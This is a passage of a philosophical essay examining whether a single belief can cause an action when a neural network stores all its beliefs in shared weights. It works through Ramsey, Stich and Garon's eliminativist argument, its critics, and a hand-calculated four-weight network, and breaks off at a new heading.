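# Can a single belief cause an action if nothing in the network stores it separately?

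## Acting on one belief and not on another

Commonsense psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs and desires. Its explanations often cite one belief and not another that the person held just as firmly. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, gave an example about Inspector Clouseau, the film detective. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief, with some ordinary background knowledge, would show that the butler lied, and Clouseau infers that he did.

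Clouseau may have drawn his conclusion from his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both. People ordinarily treat which of these happened as a question of fact and, according to Ramsey and colleagues, expect it to have a definite answer in most cases. Clouseau may have known for years that the hotel closes out of season, and that knowledge may still have played no part in this inference.

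Which belief Clouseau reasoned from matters if the hotel turns out to have been open all along. If he reasoned from the train, his conclusion stands as before. If he reasoned only from the hotel, he has lost his grounds, though he may find new ones as soon as he thinks of the train. The question is also about the particular episode in which he reached his conclusion, which may have come before he speaks. He might have worked it out last week and now only be repeating it, in which case neither belief need be active today.

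The same goes for actions. In another of the paper's examples, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at the office. She goes to the office, perhaps only because she wants to talk to her assistant. The philosopher Donald Davidson made the general point in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without doing it for that reason. The passage appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*.

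This would be uncontroversial if the head stored each belief separately. Many neural networks, however, store everything they have learned in the same set of numbers, with no separate part for any one item. If human memory works that way too, it is unclear what could make it true that Clouseau acted on his belief about the train and not on his belief about the hotel. Eliminativists, who hold that beliefs and desires do not exist because the theory that posits them is false, conclude that the claim is meaningless for such a network. Their opponents think that a belief can have its own effects without being stored separately, or that commonsense psychology never required separate storage.

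### Whether beliefs cause anything, and which belief did

An older and better-known dispute concerns whether mental states cause behaviour at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) traces it from 1643, when Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body, to its present form, which concerns mental properties. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass because of its acoustic properties, while the meaning of the word she sings contributes nothing. Perhaps the content of a belief likewise contributes nothing to behaviour. Neurons fire and muscles contract, and if every physical effect already has a sufficient physical cause, it is hard to see how the fact that the neurons' activity was about a train could also contribute.

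That worry applies equally to the beliefs about the hotel and the train. It would arise even if a mind stored every belief separately, since one could still ask whether a belief's content mattered or only the physical properties of whatever stored it. Solving it wouldn't help with Clouseau either. A philosopher could prove that beliefs cause inferences in virtue of their content and still have no idea what makes it true that this inference came from the belief about the train rather than the one about the hotel.

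The two problems are easy to confuse because writers on both describe beliefs as "causally inert". In the older dispute, the term applies to every belief on every occasion, whereas in Clouseau's case it applies only to the hotel belief on one afternoon, when another of his beliefs was not inert. If no belief ever causes anything, then Clouseau inferred his conclusion from neither belief, and the question of which one he used does not arise. The narrower question here is whether one belief and not another caused a given inference or action, assuming that beliefs can be causes.

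### Vehicles, standing beliefs and active beliefs

The word "belief" can mean what a person believes, for instance that the hotel is closed. Philosophers call this the content. It can also mean the physical state or structure in the person that carries the content, such as a pattern of connections in the brain. This is usually called the vehicle. The two differ as a piece of news differs from the paper it is printed on.

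Most contemporary philosophers of mind, by the estimate of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), accept that in the central cases a believer has in the head a representation with the same content as the belief. The entry illustrates one version of this with an imaginary robot. Somewhere in its memory the robot stores a sentence of machine language that translates as "the chemical formula for water is H2O", and when somebody asks what water consists of, the robot retrieves the sentence and computes a reply from it. A vehicle of this sort is easy to point to. If Clouseau were built like the robot, the question about him would have a simple reading: which stored sentence did he retrieve? (Other philosophers think that believing something is a matter of how a person is disposed to act and react, whatever the inner machinery. On their view the search for a vehicle may be a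 mistake from the start.)

Retrieval introduces a distinction between standing and active beliefs. A standing belief is one that a person holds over time, whether or not it is in use, while an active belief is in use in a particular episode. (Philosophers more often write "dispositional" and "occurrent".) The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a woman named Eve who believes that birds are cute. The belief may be active while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, but she still holds it for the rest of the week, when it is mostly inactive. Nearly all of a person's beliefs at a given moment are standing only. To borrow an example from Ramsey and colleagues, most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials but had not used that belief today before reading this sentence.

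Clouseau has both standing beliefs, but it is unclear which of them became active and led to his conclusion. A belief can become active without leading to the conclusion. Clouseau might think of the closed hotel while the butler talks, because he once had a bad dinner there, and still catch the lie through his belief about the train. A record of everything he thought would therefore narrow the possibilities but would not always show which belief led to the conclusion.

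### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. At any moment each unit has a numerical level of activity, its activation, and each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. Input units receive the problem in coded form, output units deliver the answer, and hidden units lie between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains the arithmetic, which is much the same for every unit. To find a unit's activation, take each unit that sends to it, multiply the sender's activation by the weight of the connection, and add up the results. In many networks the unit also has a bias, a constant that goes into the sum. A fixed function then brings the total into some range, often 0 to 1. In symbols,

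aᵢ = f(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ),

where aⱼ is the activation of sending unit j, wᵢⱼ the weight on its connection to unit i, bᵢ the bias of unit i, and f the fixed function. Suppose two senders have activations 1 and 0.5, their connections have weights 2 and −1, and the bias is zero. The sum is 1.5, and a common choice of f turns that into about 0.82. Activity passes through the network in this way, unit by unit, until the output units have their values.

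A network learns by changing its weights, a term that usually includes the biases. In the most common method, backpropagation, a training program presents an example, compares the network's output with the correct one, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It often repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. The designer decides what the input and output units stand for, but no one assigns meanings to the hidden units. Training determines how they behave, and people who inspect a hidden unit afterwards often find no single thing that it plainly represents.

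A network has two kinds of state. Activations last for one episode of processing, until the next input replaces them, while weights change only with learning. It is natural to match activations with active beliefs and weights with standing ones. Chalmers (2025) does so directly in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where a network would encode its standing attitudes in its weights and its active ones in its activations. A person asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a network's counterpart to that belief is something about its weights. Egan (1995) had proposed much the same division more cautiously in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, writing that connection strengths and learning history may well explain standing beliefs, and that the current activity of the hidden units may well explain active ones.

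There is a good argument for matching standing beliefs to weights. A person has an enormous number of standing beliefs at once, but a network, as Ramsey and colleagues point out, has at most one overall pattern of activation at a time. The thousands of things that Clouseau believes while he is thinking about lunch therefore cannot be thousands of simultaneous patterns of activation. That leaves the weights, and the difficulty about Clouseau comes from how weights store things.

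### Distributed and superposed storage

*Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes an influential early model of such storage. In the model, an experience produces a pattern of activation over a group of units. Once the pattern settles, every connection weight in the group changes a little. These changes are the memory, and the model keeps no copy of the experience. When part of the pattern later appears as a cue, the changed weights tend to bring back the rest. Each memory is spread over many connections, each of which contributes to many memories.

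That last sentence makes two claims that need to be distinguished. Storage is distributed when one item occupies many weights or units, and superposed when many items occupy the same ones. A slogan painted across a brick wall is distributed but not superposed, because each brick belongs only to that slogan. A double-exposed photograph is both, because every patch of the film has taken light from both scenes. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, whose 1991 analysis is summarised in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, observed that researchers used "distributed" for both and argued that superposition is the notion that matters. Many systems that nobody would call connectionist spread an item over many parts.

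A very small network can show superposition. It has two input units, one output unit and two weights, and its output is the weighted sum of its inputs. The input (1, 1) stands for a question about the hotel, and the right output is 4. The input (1, −1) stands for a question about the train, and the right output is 2. Starting from weights of zero, the network can learn the hotel answer by adding 2 to both weights. It can then learn the train answer by adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second. The weights are now 3 and 1, so the hotel question gives 3 + 1 = 4 and the train question gives 3 − 1 = 2, both correct. Learning each answer changed both weights, so neither weight belongs to the hotel or the train alone, and nobody could tell from the 3 alone how much of it came from learning the hotel answer.

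Engineers and psychologists have reasons to want memories to share the same weights. A memory that stores each experience separately needs room for all of them and a way to search them. McClelland and Rumelhart argue that when the traces share weights, whatever many experiences have in common builds up, and the network behaves as if it had learned a general category or rule, while keeping some of the detail of particular cases. This sharing helps the network generalise, but it also makes a single belief hard to find in the weights.

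Superposition comes in degrees, as van Gelder also noted. One network might use every weight for every item it has learned, while another might use half its weights mostly for railway timetables and the other half mostly for hotels, with some overlap. We have to examine a given network to find out how far it shares its weights among its items. The philosophical argument is easiest to state for the extreme case, in which every weight is used for every item.

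### A place of its own and a role of its own

The case against saying that Clouseau used one belief and not the other starts from the premise that the beliefs have no separate vehicles. But "separate" can mean physically discrete, with a location that nothing else shares, or functionally discrete. A state is functionally discrete if it can be gained or lost, and be active or inactive, independently of other states, wherever it is located.

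Ramsey and colleagues describe an example that critics of their argument raised. A computer running a word processor holds the sentences of a text in memory. It may store the parts of one sentence at scattered addresses, linked in such complicated ways that someone with a complete printout of the memory would struggle to find the sentence. But someone who understood the system well enough could erase that sentence, by altering the right addresses, without changing any other. The sentence is therefore functionally discrete even though it is not stored in one place.

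Parts can also be physically separate without having independent roles. In an old-fashioned string of Christmas lights, wired in series, each bulb has its own socket, but when one bulb fails, the whole string goes dark.

Clouseau can infer the lie from his belief about the train if that belief can be active while his belief about the hotel is not, wherever in his brain the two beliefs are. This requires more than being able to lose one belief without the other, which is all that deleting a single sentence from a word processor illustrates. The hotel belief must remain intact in memory but contribute nothing to the inference that day. A word processor can do the equivalent, since it can print one sentence while the others stay where they are. In both cases, asking what would have happened without an item is not enough to show whether it was used. Either of Clouseau's beliefs is enough to support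 the conclusion, so he might have reached it from the hotel belief if he had lacked the train belief.

The computer example also has a limit, because the sentence in memory is distributed but not superposed. Its pieces are scattered, but each belongs only to that sentence, so a knowledgeable person can find their addresses and erase them without damaging the rest. In a network with superposed storage, no set of weights belongs to the train alone, so there may be no equivalent addresses to find. Every weight that helps to store the train may also help to store the hotel, the butler's name and the price of a ticket, and changing it to alter one could disturb the others.

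## The argument that distributed networks have no beliefs

Shared weights make a single belief hard to find. Ramsey and colleagues went further and used shared weights to argue that if human memory works like certain networks of this kind, people have no beliefs at all.

In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether human memory works that way, and they defended only the conditional claim. Someone already convinced by connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, can use the claim to argue that people have no beliefs, while someone who finds that conclusion absurd can use it to argue that connectionism is wrong about memory. Ramsey and colleagues expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two prominent critics of connectionism, to welcome the claim.

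Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* restates the argument with two premises. The first is that commonsense psychology requires propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and play a causal role in producing other beliefs and behaviour. The second is that the networks in question violate propositional modularity. They are supposed to do so by violating one of its consequences, which Stich, following the philosopher Andy Clark, calls the principle of individual efficacy. On this principle, it usually makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a causal role in an episode, and there is usually a definite answer. If superposed storage leaves no way of saying which belief caused what, individual efficacy fails, and so does propositional modularity.

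### What commonsense psychology assumes about beliefs

Commonsense psychology sorts people by what they believe. People who believe that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and who then come to believe that there is snow in the mountains, will typically come to believe that the train will be late. This rough law covers everyone with those beliefs, however different they are in other ways. In the terminology of Ramsey and colleagues, commonsense psychology treats "believes that the train will be late" as a projectable predicate. Such a predicate is fit to appear in laws because what is true of some of the things it applies to is evidence about the rest. For example, if one copper wire conducts electricity, the next probably will too, so "is made of copper" is projectable. "Is in Henry's jacket pocket" is not, since finding one edible thing in the pocket is no reason to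 think that the other things there are edible.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrate functional discreteness with Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. Nobody finds this description incoherent. They allow that Henry could not have had the belief without knowing a good deal about cars, keys and refrigerators. They also allow that acquiring it may lead to other beliefs, such as that the keys are not in the ignition, but it may not. A person can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still look for them in the bedroom.

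Egan qualifies the example. In her version, Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, and she points out that he must then also have forgotten that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. People ordinarily count these as separate beliefs, so it is doubtful that anyone ever loses exactly one. She accepts the rest of the point, which still holds well enough because Henry can lose a few related beliefs about the phone while his other beliefs stay the same.

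Forgetting, though, only concerns whether someone has a belief. Alice's trip to the office illustrates how someone can have a mental state without acting on it. She wanted to send e-mail and to talk to her assistant, and either desire could have caused the trip. Commonsense psychology treats it as an empirical question whether one desire caused it, or the other, or both.

Ramsey and colleagues add that if Alice had not wanted to talk to her assistant, she might have gone anyway, because the idle desire to send e-mail might have taken over. So when people say that she went because she wanted to talk to her assistant, they mean something about how her decision actually came about, not that she would otherwise have stayed at home. They argue that such a claim makes no sense when applied to a distributed network.

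In many psychological models, it makes sense to ask whether a particular belief caused an action. In the semantic networks that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed around 1970, each proposition in memory has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The model answers questions by letting activation spread along the links, so there is a fact about which propositions a given search reached. A search might finish without activating "Cats have paws", for example. According to Ramsey and colleagues, nearly all models of propositional memory before connectionism, apart from those of behaviourists, were comfortably compatible with propositional modularity.

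This evidence about commonsense psychology consists only of sentences that sound acceptable to philosophers. Stich himself complained about the method. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, wrote that nearly everyone in the debate, himself included, had tried to settle what ordinary people assume about belief without doing the empirical work needed to settle it. It is also unclear whether commonsense psychology contains any assumptions. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, distinguish several things philosophers have meant by the phrase, and on some of these readings folk psychology contains no claims, so it cannot be false. Still, the Alice example is hard to dismiss, because people do ask which of two reasons someone acted on, in courtrooms and in marriages, and they expect an answer.

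### Which networks the argument covers

Ramsey and colleagues restrict their argument to networks with three features, and they admit that these features do not define a precise class.

Storage in the network must be widely distributed, meaning that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition among the units, weights and biases. This also makes the storage superposed. Some networks do not meet the condition. Egan describes one with a unit for dogs and another for fur, in which the fur unit becomes active whenever the dog unit does. The two units and the connection between them could count as the network's representation that all dogs have fur, and an experimenter could isolate it.

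The network must also be subsymbolic, a term from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. His *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) describes networks whose numerical variables correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use, so no hidden unit in such a network means "dog" or "fur".

The remaining condition is that researchers must offer the network as a model of cognition, in competition with models such as semantic networks, and not as a model of the machinery on which cognition runs. A circuit diagram of a computer shows no sentences, even though the documents stored on the computer contain them. Similarly, a defender of beliefs could accept that the brain is a distributed network and hold that it implements a system of discrete beliefs at a higher level. Ramsey and colleagues exclude this case by stipulation. But calling a network a model of cognition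 does not prevent it from implementing something else, so this possibility comes up again among the objections.

### Network A and Network B

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to show what such a network might look like. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, it has 68 weights and five biases. They trained it by backpropagation on sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. They encoded each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". They stopped training when the network consistently gave more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one.

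The table shows the training set, with a dash for each combination that was not included. Only Network B, described below, learned the entry for eggs.

| Animal (code) | fur 00001111 | paws 00110011 | fleas 00111111 | legs 00111100 | scales 00110000 | fins 00001100 | gills 00000011 | eggs 11001000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs (11000011) | true | true | true | true | false | false | – | – |
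| Cats (11001100) | true | true | true | – | – | false | false | – |
| Fish (11110000) | – | – | false | false | true | true | true | true (B only) |

The network also correctly classified statements that were not in its training set. When Ramsey and colleagues gave it the code for "Cats have legs", it answered "true", and it answered "false" to "Cats have scales". Cats resemble dogs in everything the network had learned about both, and dogs have legs.

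In a clear sense, Network A has stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it represents only this proposition. Whenever it answers a question, many weights, biases and hidden units contribute, and each also helps to encode many other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in the computation. The question would have an answer for a semantic network holding much the same information.

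Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The idea is to compare two minds that differ by one belief. In a semantic network, the difference would be one extra node. Networks A and B differ in many places throughout, and according to Ramsey and colleagues, these differences do not correspond in any systematic way to the one extra proposition that Network B learned.

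Two years earlier, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich had made a similar point about retraining a single network. Suppose the network has learned to say yes to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" and a trainer then teaches it to say no. A symbolic model could record the change by putting a negation sign in front of one stored sentence. In the network, weights change throughout, and generally no stable cluster of elements represents the proposition both before and after retraining.

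The comparison of A with B is weaker evidence than it seems. Networks usually start training from random weights, and two networks that learn the same propositions from different starting points normally end up with very different weights. A and B would therefore normally show widespread differences even if B had learned nothing extra. Finding the effect of the added belief would require separating it from the effect of the starting point.

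The codes in the table raise a more specific difficulty. The code for eggs switches on the ninth and tenth input units, which none of the other sixteen propositions use. An input unit at zero adds nothing to any hidden unit's sum, so the eight weights leading out of those two units don't affect Network B's other trained answers. An experimenter could change these weights until the network answered "false" to "Fish have eggs" without changing its other sixteen answers, which would put it in Henry's position after his nap. One way that is certain to work is to choose weights that give the four hidden units the same values as they have for "Fish have legs", which the network already answers "false".

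This is possible only because of how the propositions happened to be coded. "Dogs have fur" has no input units to itself, so it could not be deleted in the same way. Nor does the deletion show that the belief about eggs is located in those eight weights, since the answer also depends on the weights for fish and on everything between the hidden units and the output. But Ramsey and colleagues chose this belief to illustrate that a network's beliefs have no separate existence, and it can be deleted by itself.

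### What believers in the same thing have in common

Ramsey and colleagues draw another conclusion from the two networks, which Jerry Fodor had suggested to them. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur. So would a third network trained on a few more propositions, or a fourth trained on a few fewer, and each would differ from A and B as much as A and B differ from each other. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks have no projectable feature in common that a connectionist theory could describe. From the modeller's point of view, they form a "chaotically disjunctive set", which can be described only by listing its members. Commonsense psychology, by contrast, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, about which there are laws.

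The claim that the networks have no common feature is strong, and looking at the weights of two networks does not establish it. They do have a common feature at the level of activations, because in every network that uses these codes and has learned the proposition, the input 11000011 00001111 drives the output above 0.9. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that this only describes the behaviour that the shared belief was supposed to explain. They want a common inner state, and they saw none. Experiments would be needed to find out whether there is one that casual inspection misses.

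Egan doubts that commonsense psychology needs a belief to correspond to anything of interest in the description of the network. Scientists often refer to a cause at one level that has no such counterpart at the level below. Molecular geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and they aren't wrong even though the gene's complicated chemical structure may have no special place in the laws of biochemistry. By the same reasoning, "believes that dogs have fur" could be projectable in psychology, meaning that generalizations about it extend to new cases, even if the networks that satisfy it seemed to have nothing in common when described only by their weights. The analogy shows that this is possible. Showing that it is true would require laws about believers that hold across differently trained networks. Network A is too simple to have such laws, since it does nothing with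 the information that dogs have fur except report it.

### From a false theory to no beliefs

If commonsense psychology requires propositional modularity and human memory violates it, then commonsense psychology is wrong about something important, but it does not yet follow that there are no beliefs. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, and nobody thinks Copernicus showed that the planets do not exist. On the other hand, scientists stopped believing in caloric, a weightless fluid that was supposed to flow from hot things to cold ones, when they came to understand heat as the motion of molecules.

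Ramsey and colleagues report that philosophers of science have nothing close to a rule for deciding when a new theory keeps the old theory's entities and when it eliminates them. They think the best anyone can do is look for something in the new theory that could be identified with the old entities. If everything there seems deeply different from them, the right conclusion is that the old entities never existed. They call this a "judgment call". Smolensky had compared the relation between his networks and symbolic models to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics. That comparison would support keeping beliefs, since physicists arguably kept most of the things that classical mechanics was about. Ramsey and colleagues prefer the comparison with caloric, which scientists concluded did not exist.

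The argument depends on how much the states of these networks differ from beliefs. If a network contained states with most of the properties of beliefs, and lacked only the separateness of the nodes in a semantic network, it would be sensible to conclude that beliefs exist but are messier than people supposed. Stich later came to doubt that a theory's being false could ever establish that the things it describes do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports that Ramsey, by contrast, thought by 2007 that the argument had not gone far enough, because in his view such networks have no inner representations of any kind, let alone ones similar enough to beliefs.

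### Objections and replies

Some critics said that toy networks like Network A would never grow into a model of human memory. Daniel Dennett, among others, doubted that a network could learn a few thousand propositions, let alone a few hundred thousand. Others objected that Henry learns where his keys are as soon as somebody tells him, whereas a network would need extensive retraining. Large language models have removed the worry about scale. Ramsey and colleagues did not think they had to answer any of these objections, because they claimed only that if such a network models human memory, then people have no beliefs, and a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. That is correct as logic, but a conditional that is true only because its "if" clause is false gives nobody grounds for doubting that people have beliefs.

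A more damaging objection is that Network A may store its propositions discretely in a way that nobody has noticed. Its weights might store propositions as a word processor's memory stores sentences, scattered but separately erasable. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling this out, and that if someone discovered such a coding, their own argument "would be seriously undermined". They replied only that the critic must show that a hidden coding is likely, not just possible.

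This concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. If somebody might discover a discrete coding in Network A next year, and use it to find out whether a given proposition played a role in a given answer, then it already makes sense to ask whether the proposition played that role, even though nobody yet knows the answer. The argument then supports only the claim that nobody had found discrete states in networks like A, which was true and worth reporting in 1990. That claim is weaker than the claim that there are none, and much weaker than the claim that asking about them is senseless. How strongly it counts against such states depends on how hard people have looked.

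Other critics suggested that the discrete beliefs are patterns of activation in the hidden units. When Network A receives the code for "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, presumably in hundredths. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point, which could be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time, so its patterns cannot be the many beliefs that a person holds without using them.

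This objection is decisive against identifying standing beliefs with activations, but it leaves open whether activations could be active beliefs. Egan sees no reason to insist on the same account of both, and she notes that defenders of symbolic models have not given one either. A mind has too many standing beliefs to keep a separate symbol structure for each, so these defenders treat most standing beliefs as dispositions and reserve explicit symbols for the beliefs that take part in an actual mental process. If that division is acceptable for a symbolic system, it is hard to see why it would not be acceptable for a network.

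Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that a standing belief might be a lasting disposition of the network. A sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Similarly, a network that is not processing anything is still disposed to produce a certain pattern of activation if it receives the code for "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues agreed that the disposition lasts long enough, but objected that it cannot be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose the network is responding to some input while it also has dispositions to respond in certain ways to questions about the train and about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues could find no interpretation of the claim that the disposition concerning the train helped to produce the present response and the one concerning the hotel did not. They reasoned that the dispositional states in Network A are "functionally inseparable".

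That description is too strong for the whole network. Although the dispositions to accept "Fish have eggs" and "Fish have fins" share many weights in Network B, an experimenter could remove the first and leave the second. But the objection that these dispositions may be idle remains, because removing one does not show whether it did anything while it was there.

### Whether the question really makes no sense

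Egan sets out Ramsey and colleagues' argument in steps. The network has no discrete, identifiable part that represents a single proposition, so the representation of a single proposition plays no causal role in the network's computation. According to commonsense psychology, single beliefs do play causal roles. So if the best models of human cognition are networks of this sort, commonsense psychology is false. Egan objects to the first inference. It holds only if a representation must be a discrete part to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that. A representation spread across a thousand weights might have effects through all of them.

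In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) identify the assumption they think the argument depends on: if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then so is every other representation encoded in them. They offer a network as a counterexample. Even if the assumption were true, it would not support the argument's conclusion. If every belief stored in the network were active whenever the network did anything, it would make sense to ask whether the hotel belief played a part, and the answer would always be yes. Commonsense psychology would then give false answers, since it holds that some beliefs sit idle. To show instead that the question has no meaning, Ramsey and colleagues need to show that the shared weights leave nothing that could count as one belief's contribution. They have shown only that no separate part makes that contribution.

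Not all of the weights in Network A contribute every time. The code for "Dogs have fur" switches on eight of the sixteen input units, so if the layers are fully connected, half of the 64 weights between input and hidden units add nothing to that computation. The idle weights do not belong to any one belief, so this does not show that a single belief can cause an action. But the set of weights that contribute does vary from one question to the next, and it remains to be investigated whether this variation could ever correspond to one belief being in use and another not.

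Network A is a poor place to investigate whether a particular belief caused an action, because it never draws an inference from two stored beliefs. It receives the code for one proposition and returns a verdict on that proposition, whereas Clouseau reaches a new conclusion from things he already believed. When someone asks a person whether dogs have fur, it would be strange to wonder whether her belief that dogs have fleas played a part in her answer, and there is no reason to expect a better answer about a network. The closest Network A comes to an inference is its answer to "Cats have legs", which it must have reached from other things it had learned. Here Ramsey and colleagues could reasonably ask whether the answer depended on "Dogs have legs", "Cats have paws", or both, but they do not pursue the question.

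Network A always computes its answer to a given input in the same way, because its weights are fixed after training and it keeps no trace of earlier questions. But Clouseau might conclude that the butler lied from the fact about the train on one occasion and from the fact about the hotel on another, depending on what had been on his mind. A network with no state that can differ between occasions cannot do this, however it stores its beliefs, so Network A's failure is not evidence that shared storage is to blame. Such evidence would have to come from a network that stores both facts in the same weights, can conclude from either one that the butler lied, and carries over some state from one moment to the next that could affect which fact it uses.

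## Separate causal roles in shared weights

One reply to Ramsey and colleagues is that they are right that commonsense psychology requires beliefs to be able to have effects one at a time, but wrong that beliefs can't do this in a network that stores them all in the same weights.

### Forster and Saidel's counterexample

Forster and Saidel's *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* argues against the assumption that representations in the same connections must all be active together. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train and his belief about the hotel both consist in the strengths of the same thousand connections. Any signal that passes through one passes through the other, so it seems that he can never use either belief without using both. But the assumption is about every network with shared connections, so one exception is enough to refute it.

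Egan describes Forster and Saidel's exception as a very simple distributed network in which someone can add or delete a single representation, even though no discrete part of the network holds it. A single belief in such a network is one item in its repertoire, whichever parts of the network the item occupies. Egan concedes that it may be hard to tell which weights to change to remove a given proposition, whereas in a symbolic model one deletes the right data structure. She does not think this matters much, because the relations between a higher-level science and a lower-level one are rarely tidy.

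Clouseau's case requires more than adding and deleting beliefs, though. A full counterexample needs two items stored in the same connections, with only one item affecting the outcome.

William Ramsey, replying on his own, objected mainly that no feature of Forster and Saidel's model is both truly distributed and causally discrete. In a network that reserved one unit for each belief, for example, beliefs could act separately but would not be distributed, and nobody had denied that beliefs could act separately in networks of that kind. Forster and Saidel had also challenged the original paper's claim that different networks with the same belief have nothing projectable in common. Ramsey was inclined to agree with them on this point, and he proposed what the paper should have said instead.

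Ramsey's objection is about one model, but it suggests a general dilemma in which anything discrete in a network will turn out not to be distributed, and vice versa. An example small enough to work by hand can test this dilemma. It has the property that Forster and Saidel's argument depends on, though it is not their network.

### Two facts in four weights

The small network described earlier used two weights and one output unit to answer a question about the hotel and a question about the train. Adding a second output unit gives it four weights, and each answer becomes a pattern of two numbers. The cues are still k₁ = (1, 1) for the hotel and k₂ = (1, −1) for the train. The answer v₁ = (2, 1) means that the hotel is closed, and v₂ = (1, 3) means that the train is out of service.

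To store a fact, the network changes every weight at once. For each connection, multiply the activation that the answer requires of the output unit by the activation that the cue gives to the input unit, then divide by the sum of the squares of the cue's two numbers, which is 2 for both cues. The hotel fact adds [1, 1; 0.5, 0.5] to the weights, where the numbers before the semicolon are the weights into the first output unit and those after it are the weights into the second. The train fact adds [0.5, −0.5; 1.5, −1.5]. Starting from zero, the network ends up with the sum of the two:

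W = [1.5, 0.5; 2, −1].

Both cues produce the right answer. The hotel cue produces 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 at the first output unit and 2 − 1 = 1 at the second, and the train cue produces 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3.

Both facts helped set all four weights, so their storage is superposed. *Distributed vs. local representation* describes such storage as standard in feedforward networks.

Subtracting what the train fact added to the weights deletes that fact. The weights become [1, 1; 0.5, 0.5], so all four have changed, yet the hotel cue still produces exactly (2, 1). The train cue now produces (0, 0), so the network has lost only one fact, as Henry did after his nap.

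The deletion made no difference to the hotel answer because the train fact was contributing nothing to it. In general, the train fact's contribution to the reply to the hotel cue is

(k₂·k₁ / k₂·k₂) v₂,

where the dot means: multiply the matching numbers in the two cues and add the results. For these cues k₂·k₁ = (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0. The hotel cue sends activity through every weight in the network, including every weight that the train fact helped to set, and the train fact's contribution is still zero. The assumption that Forster and Saidel attacked is false.

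Deleting the train fact changes the signals in individual connections but not the activation of any unit. It therefore makes no difference to what the network concludes, which is what people are asking about when they ask which belief Clouseau reasoned from. Someone might object that the train fact is cancelled rather than idle, because it adds 0.5 to the first output unit through one connection and subtracts 0.5 through the other, and two people who push a car from opposite ends are both working. But a connection with a weight of 1.5 carries one signal of 1.5, with no separate signal of 0.5 for the train fact. Splitting the 1.5 into a hotel part and a train part is arithmetic, and the same arithmetic gives the train fact a total effect of zero on each output unit.

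### A four-weight Clouseau

Unlike Clouseau, Network A drew no inferences from stored facts and kept no trace of what came before. Both abilities are easy to add to the four-weight memory.

The network also has a "lie unit" that adds up the two output activations and switches on if the total is more than 2.5. This unit represents the conclusion that the butler lied. The hotel answer gives a total of 3 and the train answer a total of 4, so either fact is enough to switch it on. The network also keeps a trace of the last topic anyone mentioned, which supplies the cue. After talk of hotels, the butler's story produces the cue (1, 1), the network recalls that the hotel is closed, and the lie unit switches on. The train fact is still in the weights but contributes nothing. After talk of trains, the same story switches on the lie unit through the train fact, and the hotel fact contributes nothing.

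The trace could also produce (1, 0), which is exactly halfway between the two cues. The reply is then (1.5, 2), half of the hotel answer plus half of the train answer. The hotel's half adds 1.5 to the lie unit's total and the train's half adds 2. Neither is enough alone, but the total of 3.5 is, so in this case the network inferred the lie from both facts.

People allow the same three possibilities for Clouseau himself, and there is a definite answer in each case. A critic may correctly say that the trace did the selecting, but this is no objection, because what was on Clouseau's mind when the butler spoke is the sort of thing that would ordinarily explain why he thought of the train and not the hotel.

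In this network, it makes sense to ask which of two facts produced a conclusion, even though the same weights store both. This contradicts the claim under test, which was that the question makes no sense when facts share weights. The result doesn't make it likely that human memory resembles four weights and a threshold.

### Overlapping cues

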